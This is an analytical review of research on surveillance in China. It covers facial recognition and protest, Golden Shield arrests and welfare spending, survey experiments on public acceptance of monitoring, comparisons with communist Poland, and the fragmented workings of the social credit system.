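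Feng and colleagues also found that more surveillance was associated with greater satisfaction with the government. This suggests that surveillance could also reduce protest by making people feel safer, since they may then have less to complain about. That probably doesn't explain the results in *AI-tocracy*, though, because the effects in the crime study came from cameras, and cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

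ChinaFile warns that buying software doesn't mean using it, and unused purchases could make the estimate too low. If some police departments left their software unused, more or less at random, the systems that were used would have had a larger effect than the average purchase. A replication would be especially useful because the result is so close to the threshold of significance, but nobody seems to have published one.

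### Fewer protests or fewer reports

*AI-tocracy* counts unrest from news articles, which miss most Chinese protests. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022) compared how different sources covered more than 3,100 protests in three Chinese megacities. Social media captured 115 times as many protests as English-language international news, 74 times as many as domestic news and 10 times as many as dissident websites. The protests that only social media covered were often small and nonviolent.

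A fall in the news count could therefore have several causes. Police with facial recognition might prevent protests, or keep small ones from growing large enough to attract reporters. They might also be better at keeping reporters away. In the last two cases, small protests could continue, though stopping them from growing would still be a success for the police.

Beraja and colleagues find similar results for protests, demands and threats, which makes selective censorship a less likely explanation. But all three counts depend on the same news outlets, so a general reluctance to cover local trouble would affect them all. A stronger check would use protest counts that don't come from those outlets.

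### The study of street images

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, the August 2026 conference paper that located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, combines those camera locations with the locations of 136,330 protests and records of which cities bought facial recognition. Cities that had bought it had fewer protests, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. Camera density alone had no reliable association with the number of protests.

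*AI-tocracy* also found that facial recognition matters, that cameras make it more effective, and that cameras alone achieve little. Gaps in news coverage are unlikely to explain both results, because the protest data in this study almost certainly come from social media. The number of protests exactly matches the number in CASM-China, a dataset of protests that a deep-learning system identified in posts from 2010 to mid-2017 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Zhang and Pan, who built the dataset, found that censorship did not substantially limit the system's ability to identify events.

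The new study reports an association between purchases and protest, so cause and effect are still uncertain. The paper's summary gives neither the size of the decline nor a margin of error. If the protest data end in 2017, they exclude the years of heaviest buying, and the cities with facial recognition would be early adopters that may have been unusual in other ways. CASM-China also contains relatively few ethnic and religious conflicts, so it is poor evidence about Xinjiang or Tibet, where surveillance has been most intense.

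The paper explains its results by distinguishing two uses of surveillance. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move, while facial recognition turns video into a list of names, so police can act against organizers before a protest grows. Beraja and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which police use the technology to spot new faces at a protest, follow suspicious people in daily life and deter others from joining, but their evidence is anecdotal.

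Some products are designed for early intervention. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, the camera maker Dahua launched software in 2021 that raises an alarm when someone displays a banner. Charles Rollet of IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, saw no reason to detect banners automatically except to track protests. But it isn't known which police forces use the software, which came out too late to explain results from the 2010s.

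Counts of protests cannot show whether police detained the organizers or people stayed home out of fear. In a press account, *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, Laursen presents the finding as showing that people protest less when police can identify them more easily. That may be true, but *AI-tocracy* does not measure whether identification became easier or whether people knew about it.

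### Where protests move

People can avoid cameras they can see. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes cameras in China as a prominent part of daily life, at busy intersections and in crowded public places. Criminals respond by moving elsewhere, which *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (Liang, Liu and colleagues) lists among the limits on what cameras can achieve.

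Protesters also seem to move short distances away from cameras. In the street-image study, cameras reduced protest in the most heavily monitored places, but only within 200 metres. There were signs of additional protests between 200 and 400 metres away, and no effect beyond that. Cameras therefore changed where people protested without changing the number of protests in the city.

The evidence for displacement is only suggestive, perhaps partly because displacement is hard to detect. A ring between 200 and 400 metres from a point has three times the area of the circle inside it. If every protest that left the circle moved to the ring, protests per square metre would rise there by only a third as much as they fell inside the circle. That increase could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the number of protests.

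*AI-tocracy* counts all the unrest in a prefecture, so protests moving to another prefecture could explain its results, but protests moving to the next block could not. Suppose favourable weather would lead to 10 protests in each of two neighbouring prefectures, but facial recognition in one drives two of its protests to the other. The counts are then 8 and 12. Comparing them suggests that the technology prevented four protests, although the total is still 20.

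Protests can also inspire others elsewhere, so the comparison may understate the technology's effect. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) used 13.2 billion microblog posts to study protests and strikes between 2009 and 2017, and found that social media had a sizeable effect on their spread between cities, despite strict censorship. Suppose the two protests that facial recognition stopped would have inspired one in the neighbouring prefecture. The prefecture with the technology would then have 8 protests and its neighbour 9, a difference of one, although the technology had prevented three.

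"Favourable weather" in *AI-tocracy* depends partly on whether people are protesting elsewhere, so the study also measures how readily a prefecture's residents join wider protests. A local government that deleted posts about distant protests might make its residents less likely to join. If such governments also bought more facial recognition, the study would attribute some of the effect of censorship to the technology.

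People may postpone a protest instead of moving it. Beraja and colleagues count unrest by the quarter, so a delay of a few days or weeks usually doesn't change their result. A longer delay would make suppression look more effective than it was, because the protest would fall in a later quarter.

The effect might also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first but that this effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. They study everyday compliance, though, and people may get used to a traffic camera more easily than to the prospect of arrest. *AI-tocracy* adds old and new contracts together, so it cannot show whether a system that deterred protesters in its first year still did so in its fourth.

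### Local unrest and the regime

Local unrest is a poor measure of the danger to the Chinese government, partly because the protests that threaten it most are among the hardest to count. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* found that censorship affects social media data less than people often assume, except for data on protests against the regime.

Suppressing local protest may even hurt the central government. Beraja and colleagues cite Peter Lorentzen's argument that news reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what local officials would prefer to hide. Officials who use facial recognition to stop villagers from protesting against a corrupt land sale may make their prefecture look well governed. But the villagers remain angry, and Beijing doesn't get the warning that news of a protest would have given it.

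Still, local control has some value to the regime. Unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely, and protests spread between cities, so stopping a small protest may occasionally prevent a much larger one. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI provides part of China's coercive capacity. In a footnote, they say they do not take their findings to mean that AI is the main source of the country's political stability, and add "(yet)".

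## What surveillance does to arrests, public spending and citizens' behaviour

Xu studied China's Golden Shield Project and found that counties that received new police surveillance systems before 2013 went on to spend more on security and detain more political activists than other counties. Their welfare spending also grew more slowly.

### Radicals and moderates

Xu argues that rulers buy off nearly everyone when they can't identify their opponents. The argument depends on a distinction between radicals, who are likely to organize protests, and moderates, who have milder grievances. A protest needs both groups. Moderates are fairly cheap to win over, but winning over a radical may cost more than imprisoning one, and a radical who accepts a benefit can go back to organizing later. Universal benefits such as pensions and clinics satisfy enough moderates to leave the radicals without followers,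 but a ruler who can identify the radicals would rather jail them.

Suppose that 10 of a town's 100 discontented residents are radicals. If the police arrest 10 of the 100 at random, they will catch one radical on average and give the families of nine moderates a new grievance. If a database helps the police identify eight of the radicals, arrests become much more useful, and welfare payments such as pensions become less necessary. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

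Other scholars expect the opposite. If governments use surveillance mainly to learn what citizens want, they should spend more on welfare where they find discontent. Xu limits his prediction to stable dictatorships without large revenues from resources such as oil, since rulers with that money can afford to buy more support.

### Security spending and political prisoners

The spending data cover about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, a period that includes the first phase of the Golden Shield but ends before the street cameras. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectural police bureaus for their work in completing this phase. Xu takes the awards as a sign that those prefectures had working systems by the end of 2005 and that the other 280 did not.

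Xu estimates, using difference-in-differences, that counties with the system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which weights the comparison counties so that their earlier spending trends match those of counties with the system, gives 6.9%. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the extra county spending was not simply the cost of the equipment.

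The awards are a weak point because a police bureau that wins a national award may be unusually ambitious or well connected, and may get a larger budget for that reason. Spending in the two groups followed similar trends before 2006, so lasting differences between them are a less likely explanation, but the award itself could have helped a bureau ask for more money. The data also cover only two years after the first phase ended.

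The evidence on arrests is stronger. It comes from the second phase, when the ministry and provincial governments installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and urban districts. The cameras began operating in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Officials spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces to demonstrate the cameras to other areas, and past political arrests did not predict which places they chose.

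Xu counts prisoners using a US congressional commission's database, which draws on lists from human rights organizations. It contains 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017, 82% of them for political offences such as speech or association. The average county had 0.13 detentions a year. The cameras added about 0.1, with estimates ranging from 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the model and on whether Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang are included.

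Xu describes this increase as almost a doubling, although 0.1 is closer to three-quarters of the average. It amounts to one more known political prisoner every ten years in a county of about half a million residents, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The theory predicts a small number, because police who can identify the organizers don't need to arrest many others. The true figure is probably higher, since the database includes only cases that became known abroad. But some of the increase could come from better reporting, if human rights groups became better at documenting cases in cities, where the cameras were.

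By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide from surveillance, but he can't tell from his data which explanation is right. The other counties may also have caught up, since the pilots were meant to be copied and counties all over China were buying cameras by the late 2010s. In that case the effect may have continued without showing up in the comparison, because there was no longer an unwatched group to compare with.

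### Slower growth in welfare

In the first phase, counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than the comparison predicts, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. The change in education spending was too small to distinguish from chance. Welfare spending rose everywhere, but more slowly where police had the new system.

Xu argues that counties did not simply move money from welfare to the police, because the welfare cuts were about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. Without the uncertain result for education, they were still about 40% larger. The comparison holds total spending constant, so the rest of the money must have gone to something else. Xu notes elsewhere that county leaders like to spend what they save on large development projects, which help them win promotion.

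The evidence from the camera phase is less convincing. Hospital beds grew 2.4% more slowly in pilot counties, but there was no clear effect on the number of welfare centres, their beds or school enrolment. The largest reductions were in harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops, which Xu uses as a proxy for government support to farmers. But harvests also fall when a county urbanises, whether or not it has cameras.

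The evidence for the two halves of the theory therefore comes mostly from different technologies. The welfare spending result comes from databases and the prisoner result from cameras. No single dataset shows the same system both increasing arrests and slowing welfare spending.

Neither result measures the effect of AI. All the pilot cameras were in place by 2012, before Chinese police bought facial recognition on a large scale, though some counties may have added it before the prisoner data end in 2017. A government can shift towards targeted repression without AI, as Venezuela's did. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them to officials in a simple computer program. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of voters identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3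 percentage points.

If Xu's theory is right, AI that identifies opponents more accurately should push governments further in the same direction. But we can't infer the size of AI's effect from that of the Golden Shield. Its databases may already have exposed the opponents who were easiest to find, leaving less for AI to add. AI could add a great deal, however, if the databases were nearly useless against people with no police record.

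### Informers and software

Surveillance also changes the behaviour of people the police never arrest. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* compared reactions to informers and to digital monitoring among 539 students surveyed at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students answered on paper because people who suspect online monitoring might censor themselves in an online survey.

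All of them read about a university that had moved students from a new dormitory to a bad old one and refused to refund the difference in rent. The students in the story were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education, and those who took part risked interrogation and a mark on their record. One group then read that the university used student informers, another that it monitored students digitally, and a third that it didn't know who was taking part. About two-thirds of the participants answered the same questions before and after this information, and the main results come from them:

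| Change compared with no surveillance | Average answer | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university authorities (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | small, not significant |
| Willingness to join the online complaint (1–4) | 2.3 | negative, not significant | −0.28 |
| Expected share of other students joining | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

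Digital monitoring deterred students at least as well as informers did, and did less damage to their trust in the authorities and approval of them. Xu thinks this is because people are sensitive to the presence of other people, and software doesn't require a friend or roommate to inform on them. This could explain why digital surveillance has expanded with so little opposition.

The comparison is skewed in software's favour, though. The text about informers reminded students of betrayal and of people trading secrets for personal gain, so it is not surprising that they trusted one another less afterwards. The protest was an online complaint, which software can detect more easily than a roommate can. Digital monitoring made students less willing to complain online but had almost no effect on what they would say to fellow students in person.

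The most important result may be that both kinds of surveillance made students expect a much lower turnout. Xu's analysis suggests that this expectation, rather than distrust, discouraged them from joining. The analysis can't fully separate cause from correlation, because students who are eager to protest may also assume that others are.

Xu also looked for similar effects outside the university, using a national survey that was already under way when explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people on 12 August 2015. The rate of censorship on Weibo rose tenfold. Compared with internet users who answered the survey in the two weeks before the explosions, those who answered in the two weeks after were less likely to think that the law protected their right to criticize the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. The change was larger in provinces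 with more pilot camera counties. Trust between people did not change.

Approval of the government did fall, which Xu attributes to the disaster itself. The disaster could also explain some of the other changes, since people who watched officials mishandle an explosion might expect them to mishandle a petition too. The increase in digital repression after the explosions was also mostly censorship, so this is weaker evidence about surveillance than the experiment is.

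### Which monitoring people accept

Chinese citizens accept street cameras much more readily than monitoring of their phones. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 internet users, most of them young, in the spring of 2023. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 3.30 for cameras in residential compounds and about 2.7 for tracking a phone's location. Support for analysing what people do on their phones, including their messages and searches, averaged 2.2, which is close to "oppose".

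Everyone in the survey read that surveillance helps to fight crime and epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens' daily lives and suppress dissent, with real examples of officials using pandemic health codes to stop people from withdrawing their money from banks, and cameras to watch homeowners who were defending their property rights. Reading this reduced support by 4% for public cameras, 5.4% for residential cameras, 11.6% for location tracking and 12.6% for analysis of phone use. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) found that telling students about the repressive potential of China's social credit system also reduced their support for it.

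"Resistance" in Chen and Zhan's title means lower approval in a survey, not protest. People who had read about the political uses of cameras still supported the cameras on average. The larger problem for the government is that its police favour the tools that citizens dislike. Officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that they preferred location tracking because it was accurate and needed only city-level permission.

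In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka gave 4,507 people in China information about eight kinds of digital surveillance and censorship. Learning about their repressive side reduced support, mainly by weakening positive feelings and only slightly by increasing negative ones. The effects were strongest when the control seemed personal, which suggests that people object most when they imagine themselves as the target.

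Guo's study of surveillance in Shaanxi province found that many citizens did not feel at risk in ordinary life, and 46% of respondents had no interest in petitions or protests anyway. The government also presents surveillance as a form of care. When Guo showed people an official message about cameras helping to look after children and the elderly, their support for more surveillance rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

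### Cameras and crime

Support for cameras is partly practical, because cameras reduce crime. In the Chinese cities that Feng and colleagues studied, denser camera networks also made people feel safer, and they worked longer hours as a result. Preventing one crime cost about $6,400, which Feng and colleagues consider good value.

This complicates Xu's distinction between repression and co-optation, because safety is also a public benefit. A county that buys cameras and slows its welfare spending may be offering residents safety in place of some welfare, as well as preparing to arrest people.

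The gain in perceived safety may be small, however. Liang and colleagues matched 22,572 police contracts for cameras with surveys of Chinese workers in 2016 and 2018. Their regression implies that 10% more spending per person raised perceived safety by about 0.002 units, not the 0.2 units, or a third of a standard deviation, that they report. The coefficient is 0.020 on the logarithm of spending, and a 10% increase raises that logarithm by only 0.095. Doubling the spending would add 0.014 units. Perceived safety rose only among locals, not among migrants from elsewhere in China, and only in cities where people already trusted the local authorities. Cameras may therefore do more to reassure people who are content with their government than to win over those who are not.

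### Backlash in communist Poland

Surveillance can also provoke the opposition it is supposed to prevent. In Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, the communist secret police recruited neighbours, colleagues and priests as informers. Between 1980 and 1986, municipalities with more secret police officers had more strikes by Solidarity, the independent trade union that later helped bring down the regime. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, or 0.16 after allowing for fixed differences between places and years.

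The secret police might have sent officers to places where they expected trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether surveillance affected protests. The way the Catholic Church assigned priests partly solves this problem. The Church decided where priests served, and it had assigned most of them before the secret police began pressuring priests to spy, so whether a town had a priest who would give in was partly a matter of chance. Priests who did give in helped recruit other informers, and decades later their towns had more officers and more protests. The secret police may still have tried harder to compromise priests in restless towns, although earlier protests and sabotage don't predict where they succeeded.

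Dissidents' memoirs and interviews suggest two reasons for the backlash. Being watched made people angry, and it made them suspect one another of informing. The best way to prove you weren't an informer was to defy the regime openly. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined an opposition group in Katowice, its members suspected him until he took part in a public hunger strike.

In the late 1970s, by contrast, places with more officers had less quiet resistance, such as shirking during the "voluntary" Saturday work that the state demanded. Fear may explain some of this, but union leaders also discouraged sabotage because it would have given the government an excuse for violence.

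The Polish case is consistent with the student experiment. Informers also made the Chinese students think much less of the authorities, but the students had no organisation like Solidarity to turn their resentment into action. Poland's surveillance was also clumsy enough for people to notice, and it went on for decades. Software gives citizens fewer people to suspect of betrayal or be angry at, so a backlash against it is less likely.

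China still relies on people as well as software. According to Guo, grid workers and other neighbourhood agents visit former prisoners and past protesters, and lose pay if a complaint turns into collective action. In her data, complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more agents, but the number of cameras made no difference. Unlike the Polish informers, these agents work openly and can offer help as well as threats.

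### Hidden opinions

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. It causes the dictator's dilemma and can also make a dictatorship collapse unexpectedly.

Suppose ten people oppose the government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on, so all ten end up on the street. If police detain the second person, the first still protests, but the third stays at home because only one person is protesting, and so does everyone else. The crowd shrinks from ten to one, although none of the remaining nine has changed their mind. Surveillance can have the same effect without any arrest if it convinces people that others won't come, as it convinced the students in Xu's experiment.

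The reverse can also happen. If something prompts one cautious person to protest, nine others may follow, and neither the government nor the protesters will have expected it.

Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, also affects the surveys. Chen and Zhan tried to correct for it by measuring how often people skipped political questions compared with harmless ones. Their results held, but this method doesn't detect people who answer and lie. Guo and Kostka found that attitudes worsened much more when they asked about hypothetical situations than about real ones. People may have been afraid to criticize real policies, or persuaded themselves that the surveillance they live with is acceptable.

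Still, fear can't explain all the approval of cameras. People who were just giving the safe answer would have approved of phone monitoring too, but many respondents told Chen and Zhan that they opposed it. The experiments may also understate how much people dislike political surveillance. Reading about repression gives respondents a reason to be more careful, so some whose opinion of the government fell may not have said so.

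### Belief in an all-seeing state

A protester can't know the chance that a camera will identify them, so they decide whether to protest based on their own estimate. If police can identify 5% of a crowd but everyone believes the figure is 50%, people will behave as if the system were ten times as effective as it is.

The best evidence that the mere belief that they are being watched can deter people comes from a study of crime in a democracy. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón studied cameras that the Colombian city of Medellín installed in more or less random places. The city did not increase its capacity to monitor them, and prosecutors could not use the footage. Both crime and arrests fell. If the cameras had worked by helping police catch criminals, arrests should have risen, at least at first. Offenders apparently stayed away because they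 thought someone was watching.

There is no equivalent test for political protest. Nobody seems to have measured, in the same city, both what Chinese citizens believe about facial recognition and what it can do. Xu's prisoner data suggest that the fear has some basis, since arrests rose where the cameras went up.

Experience is the most obvious thing that could undermine the belief. People who break a rule in front of a camera and hear nothing more about it will lower their estimate of the risk. This may be why the effect wore off in Chen and Zhan's study of everyday compliance, which used two national surveys that coincided with Chinese pilot surveillance projects. Even reinforcing the surveillance did not keep compliance up.

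Beliefs about political surveillance may last longer, because few people will protest just to test whether the police come. If someone does and goes unpunished, censors can stop the news from spreading. People are most likely to stop believing in the surveillance when many of them see it fail at once, for example when a crowd defies the police and its members are still free a week later.

A government can try to keep people believing that surveillance will catch them by publicizing punishments, but too much publicity reduces support for surveillance by making people feel that it is aimed at them. A system that works reduces the need for publicity. People stop fearing an ineffective system once enough of them test it, whereas facial recognition that can identify most of a crowd would confirm the fears of anyone who tested it.

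## How China's social credit schemes work in practice

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, company compliance records and local schemes for enforcing legal and social obligations. Different agencies run them, mostly with ordinary databases of court judgments, fines and licences. The system does not give every citizen a score computed by AI. It is therefore poor evidence of what AI does for a dictatorship, though some penalties are severe and courts have imposed them on journalists and lawyers.

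Scholars who have studied the rules mostly agree that the system is fragmented. Rogier Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, described an ecosystem of initiatives that share a similar logic, as opposed to one integrated machine for social control. Chuncheng Liu put the same point into a title, *Multiple Social Credit Systems in China* (2019). Hannah Klöber, in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Rules for Ensuring the Accuracy of Social Credit Data* (2023), also sees a set of linked initiatives, whose basic national components are shared databases and joint penalties. The best-known parts have little in common:

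| Part | Who runs it | Data | Use of AI | Effect of a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | The courts | Judgments that people have not obeyed | None needed | No flights, fast trains or luxury spending |
| Company records | National planners and industry regulators | Licences, fines, taxes, inspections | Mostly fixed indicators | Closer supervision, fewer subsidies and contracts |
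| Rongcheng's points | The city government | Fines, awards, volunteering | None needed | Lost perks, a lower grade |
| Sesame Credit | Ant Group, a private company | Payments, purchases, contacts | Yes | Deposits to pay, fewer perks |

### The 2014 plan

The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, covers trustworthiness as well as the ability to repay a loan. Minxin Pei recounts in China Leadership Monitor that in 2013 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to "commend honesty and punish dishonesty", in a short passage that few people noticed at the time. The scale of the project became clear seven months later, when the State Council issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014).

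The State Council, China's cabinet, was worried about counterfeit goods, unsafe food, tax evasion and academic fraud, and thought that cheats were punished too lightly. It told regulators to keep credit records in dozens of fields, from fireworks factories to travel agencies, and to set up blacklists in every sector. It also wanted a credit record for every person in the country, especially those in professions such as law, teaching, journalism and tour guiding. Agencies would share their records so that people who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step".

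The outline contains no plan to combine these records into one score per citizen, and it doesn't mention AI. The 2020 deadline applied to laws, standards and data sharing. The passage closest to the popular image is about the internet. In it, the State Council asks officials to evaluate individual users' online behaviour and "record their credit rank". People who committed fraud or spread rumours online would go on a blacklist and face limits on their online activity. The rank would have covered only online behaviour, but officials could easily have used it against critics.

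### The courts' blacklist

The ban on buying plane tickets, probably the most famous social credit penalty, comes from the courts. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a list of people and companies that have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay money. Under rules from 2017, a court can list people who are able to pay but refuse, who hide their assets, or who ignore an order limiting their spending. A listing lasts two years on most grounds, and courts can add up to three more for violence or several kinds of misconduct. The court must remove anyone who pays.

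People on the blacklist are not allowed to fly, take the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or buy property. They also may not pay for expensive private schools, which is probably the source of the story that children of people with low scores can't attend good schools. The courts can impose the same spending limits on debtors who are not on the blacklist.

A court decides whom to list, and ticket sellers check a customer's identity number against the list. These steps don't need AI and could have been done with a database from the 1990s.

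The list grew as the Chinese economy slowed. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2023 that it contained 8.5 million people, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. China's National Public Credit Information Center reported that the courts' restrictions had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets by the end of 2018. These figures count attempts rather than people, so a debtor who tried ten times was counted ten times.

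### Company compliance records

Companies are the main target of social credit. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, found in 2021 that official documents on the system dealt with companies far more often than with individuals. Every company has an 18-digit credit code, under which regulators file its licences, fines and other records. Anyone can look up many of these records on Credit China, a government website.

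Regulators have long graded companies too, but the rules have varied from place to place. In March 2026 the State Council General Office's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* introduced a common scale from A to D. The National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency, grades a company's overall compliance, and industry regulators grade it within their sectors. A company with a D overall cannot get an A from its industry regulator. Regulators supervise companies according to their grades and consult the grades when awarding subsidies. Private agencies separately rate the risk that a company will default.

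AI does not appear in the plan. Agencies must publish their rules, and companies may appeal against a grade or apply to clear an old offence from their record. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presented the plan partly as a way to help small companies borrow. Seriously dishonest companies still face severe penalties, including bans on government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, according to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

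### Points in Rongcheng

Some cities scored their residents. The most famous is Rongcheng, a small city on the coast of Shandong province, which began its scheme in 2013. Simina Mistreanu described it in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018), an article for *Foreign Policy*. Every adult started with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. They could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity.

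The total determined a resident's grade:

| Points | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1,050 or more | AAA |
| 1,030–1,049 | AA |
| 960–1,029 | A |
| 850–959 | B |
| 600–849 | C |
| Below 600 | D |

A resident whose conduct neither earned nor lost points kept a score of 1,000 and an A rating. Each traffic ticket deducted five points, and it took nine tickets to lower the rating to a B. A city-level award was just enough to raise someone with a clean record to AA. Some offences lowered the rating directly, regardless of points, and a conviction for drunk driving meant an immediate C.

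The rewards were modest. Residents with the top grade could rent public bicycles without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating bill and received better terms on bank loans. A low grade could count against someone who wanted an honour or a promotion in the public sector.

Other rules were plainly political. Zeyi Yang, in *MIT Technology Review* (2022), described a 2016 version under which "spreading harmful information" on the messaging service WeChat, forums or blogs cost 50 points. One such post would take a resident with 1,000 points down to 950, from an A to a B. Winning a national sports or cultural competition added only 40 points. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters online about a medical dispute, enough to take someone with 1,000 points down to a D.

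Rongcheng scored its residents without using AI to watch them. Officials entered the points and, according to the city's credit office, needed official documents to back up each change. In some villages, appointed residents wrote down their neighbours' good and bad deeds. One neighbourhood that Mistreanu visited had added its own penalties, including one for illegally spreading religion. This kind of monitoring is closer to the work of the grid workers and informers described in the previous sections than to facial recognition.

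### Sesame Credit

Ant Financial (now Ant Group), a private company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in January 2015. Its algorithm gave users of the payment app Alipay a score between 350 and 950, based on their credit history, ability to meet obligations, personal details, shopping and payment habits, and contacts. The company did not publish the formula.

People chose whether to join Sesame Credit, and a high score worked much like a loyalty card, letting them rent bicycles or book hotels without a deposit. A low score mostly meant paying the usual deposit. But the scheme was linked to the state. The Supreme People's Court shared its blacklist with Sesame Credit in 2015, and debtors on the list lost points.

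The central bank had invited Ant and seven other companies to prepare to run personal credit agencies, but in 2017 it declined to license any of them, partly because of conflicts of interest. A company that sells goods and loans has reasons to give good scores to its best customers. In 2018 the bank licensed a new agency, Baihang Credit, in which all eight companies held shares. The decision not to license Ant is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ant's Sesame Credit was a prototype of the state's own score.

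### Beijing's limits on local schemes

Local scores drew criticism inside China before the 2014 outline. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began grading residents from A to D in 2010 and deducted points from people who petitioned the authorities in ways it considered improper. Chinese state media compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation.

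Central officials later had their own reason to object, because if any city could invent offences and penalties, the same behaviour could be punished severely in one place and ignored in the next. A city could also use its ratings to keep out competitors from elsewhere. In 2019 the NDRC said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Vincent Brussee found in *China's Social Credit Score* (MERICS, 2022) that pilot cities then either dropped their scores or made them voluntary, with no serious consequences for a low one.

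In December 2020 the State Council's General Office told agencies that they needed a legal basis to record someone's misconduct, blacklist them or punish them. Almost five years later, Chongqing's Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2025) was still forwarding this guidance to the district's departments.

Two national lists now put the guidance into practice. One covers the data that public bodies may put in a credit record, and the other covers the penalties. The National Development and Reform Commission's *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) has 13 categories of data, including business registrations, court judgments, administrative penalties, professional qualifications, broken contracts and official honours. Camera footage, private messages and browsing histories are not among the categories. Public bodies may collect other information for their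 work but may not use it as public credit information.

The catalogue also names about 40 blacklists and the agencies responsible for each. Most concern a trade, such as construction, tourism or parcel delivery. A few cover only individuals, including one for people who fail to meet their military obligations and one for people who abuse public housing.

The second list contains 14 penalties of three kinds. Some take away rights, such as the right to enter an industry, hold certain positions, leave the country or continue in education. Others take away advantages, such as subsidies and awards, or bring closer supervision. The rest are decisions by private organizations, such as a bank's decision to lend more cautiously.

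These limits have gaps, because a local legislature can add data and penalties by passing a regulation, and central party and government policy documents count as a legal basis alongside statutes. The party can therefore widen the system without passing a law. In 2025, Heilongjiang province used the local exception to issue a supplementary list of penalties, though it restricted the list to a few types and said one aim was to prevent overuse.

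A national law would settle more of this, but China has been slow to pass one. The NDRC and other authorities published a draft in November 2022, which Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called an initial trial balloon. The draft mostly compiled existing practice. The government's action plan for 2024–2025 called for faster work on the law, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's bill tracker, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not enacted.

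Central guidelines have partly filled the gap. The party and State Council General Offices' *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025) contain 23 measures. Under the first, a government department can get a bad record and less access to public funds if its officials break promises, for example to investors. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that the guidelines still did not create a universal score for people and companies, and that they focused mainly on trust between businesses.

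By late 2026 the system was more uniform but still had no single score. New national lists, again with 13 categories of data and 14 penalties, replaced the 2025 editions in April, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS, explains how rules that took effect the same month changed the way companies clear their records. Industry regulators had until the end of the year to remove company ratings that local authorities had created without following national rules.

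Local governments are still writing their own rules. In July, Liaoning province approved the *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee, 2026), which cover individuals as well as companies. The regulations define social credit as how far people and organizations meet their legal and contractual obligations, and put the work under the party committee's leadership.

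### Public approval and the effect of blacklists

Most Chinese citizens say they approve of social credit. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka 2019) reports a survey of 2,209 internet users in early 2018, in which about 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was higher among richer, better-educated and urban respondents, the groups one might expect to care most about privacy.

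It isn't clear which system respondents were approving of. More than 80% used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7% knew they were in a local government one. When asked about "social credit", many may have been thinking of perks such as renting a bicycle without a deposit. Fear could also have inflated the approval figure, as with the surveys about cameras, and the survey left out people who were not online.

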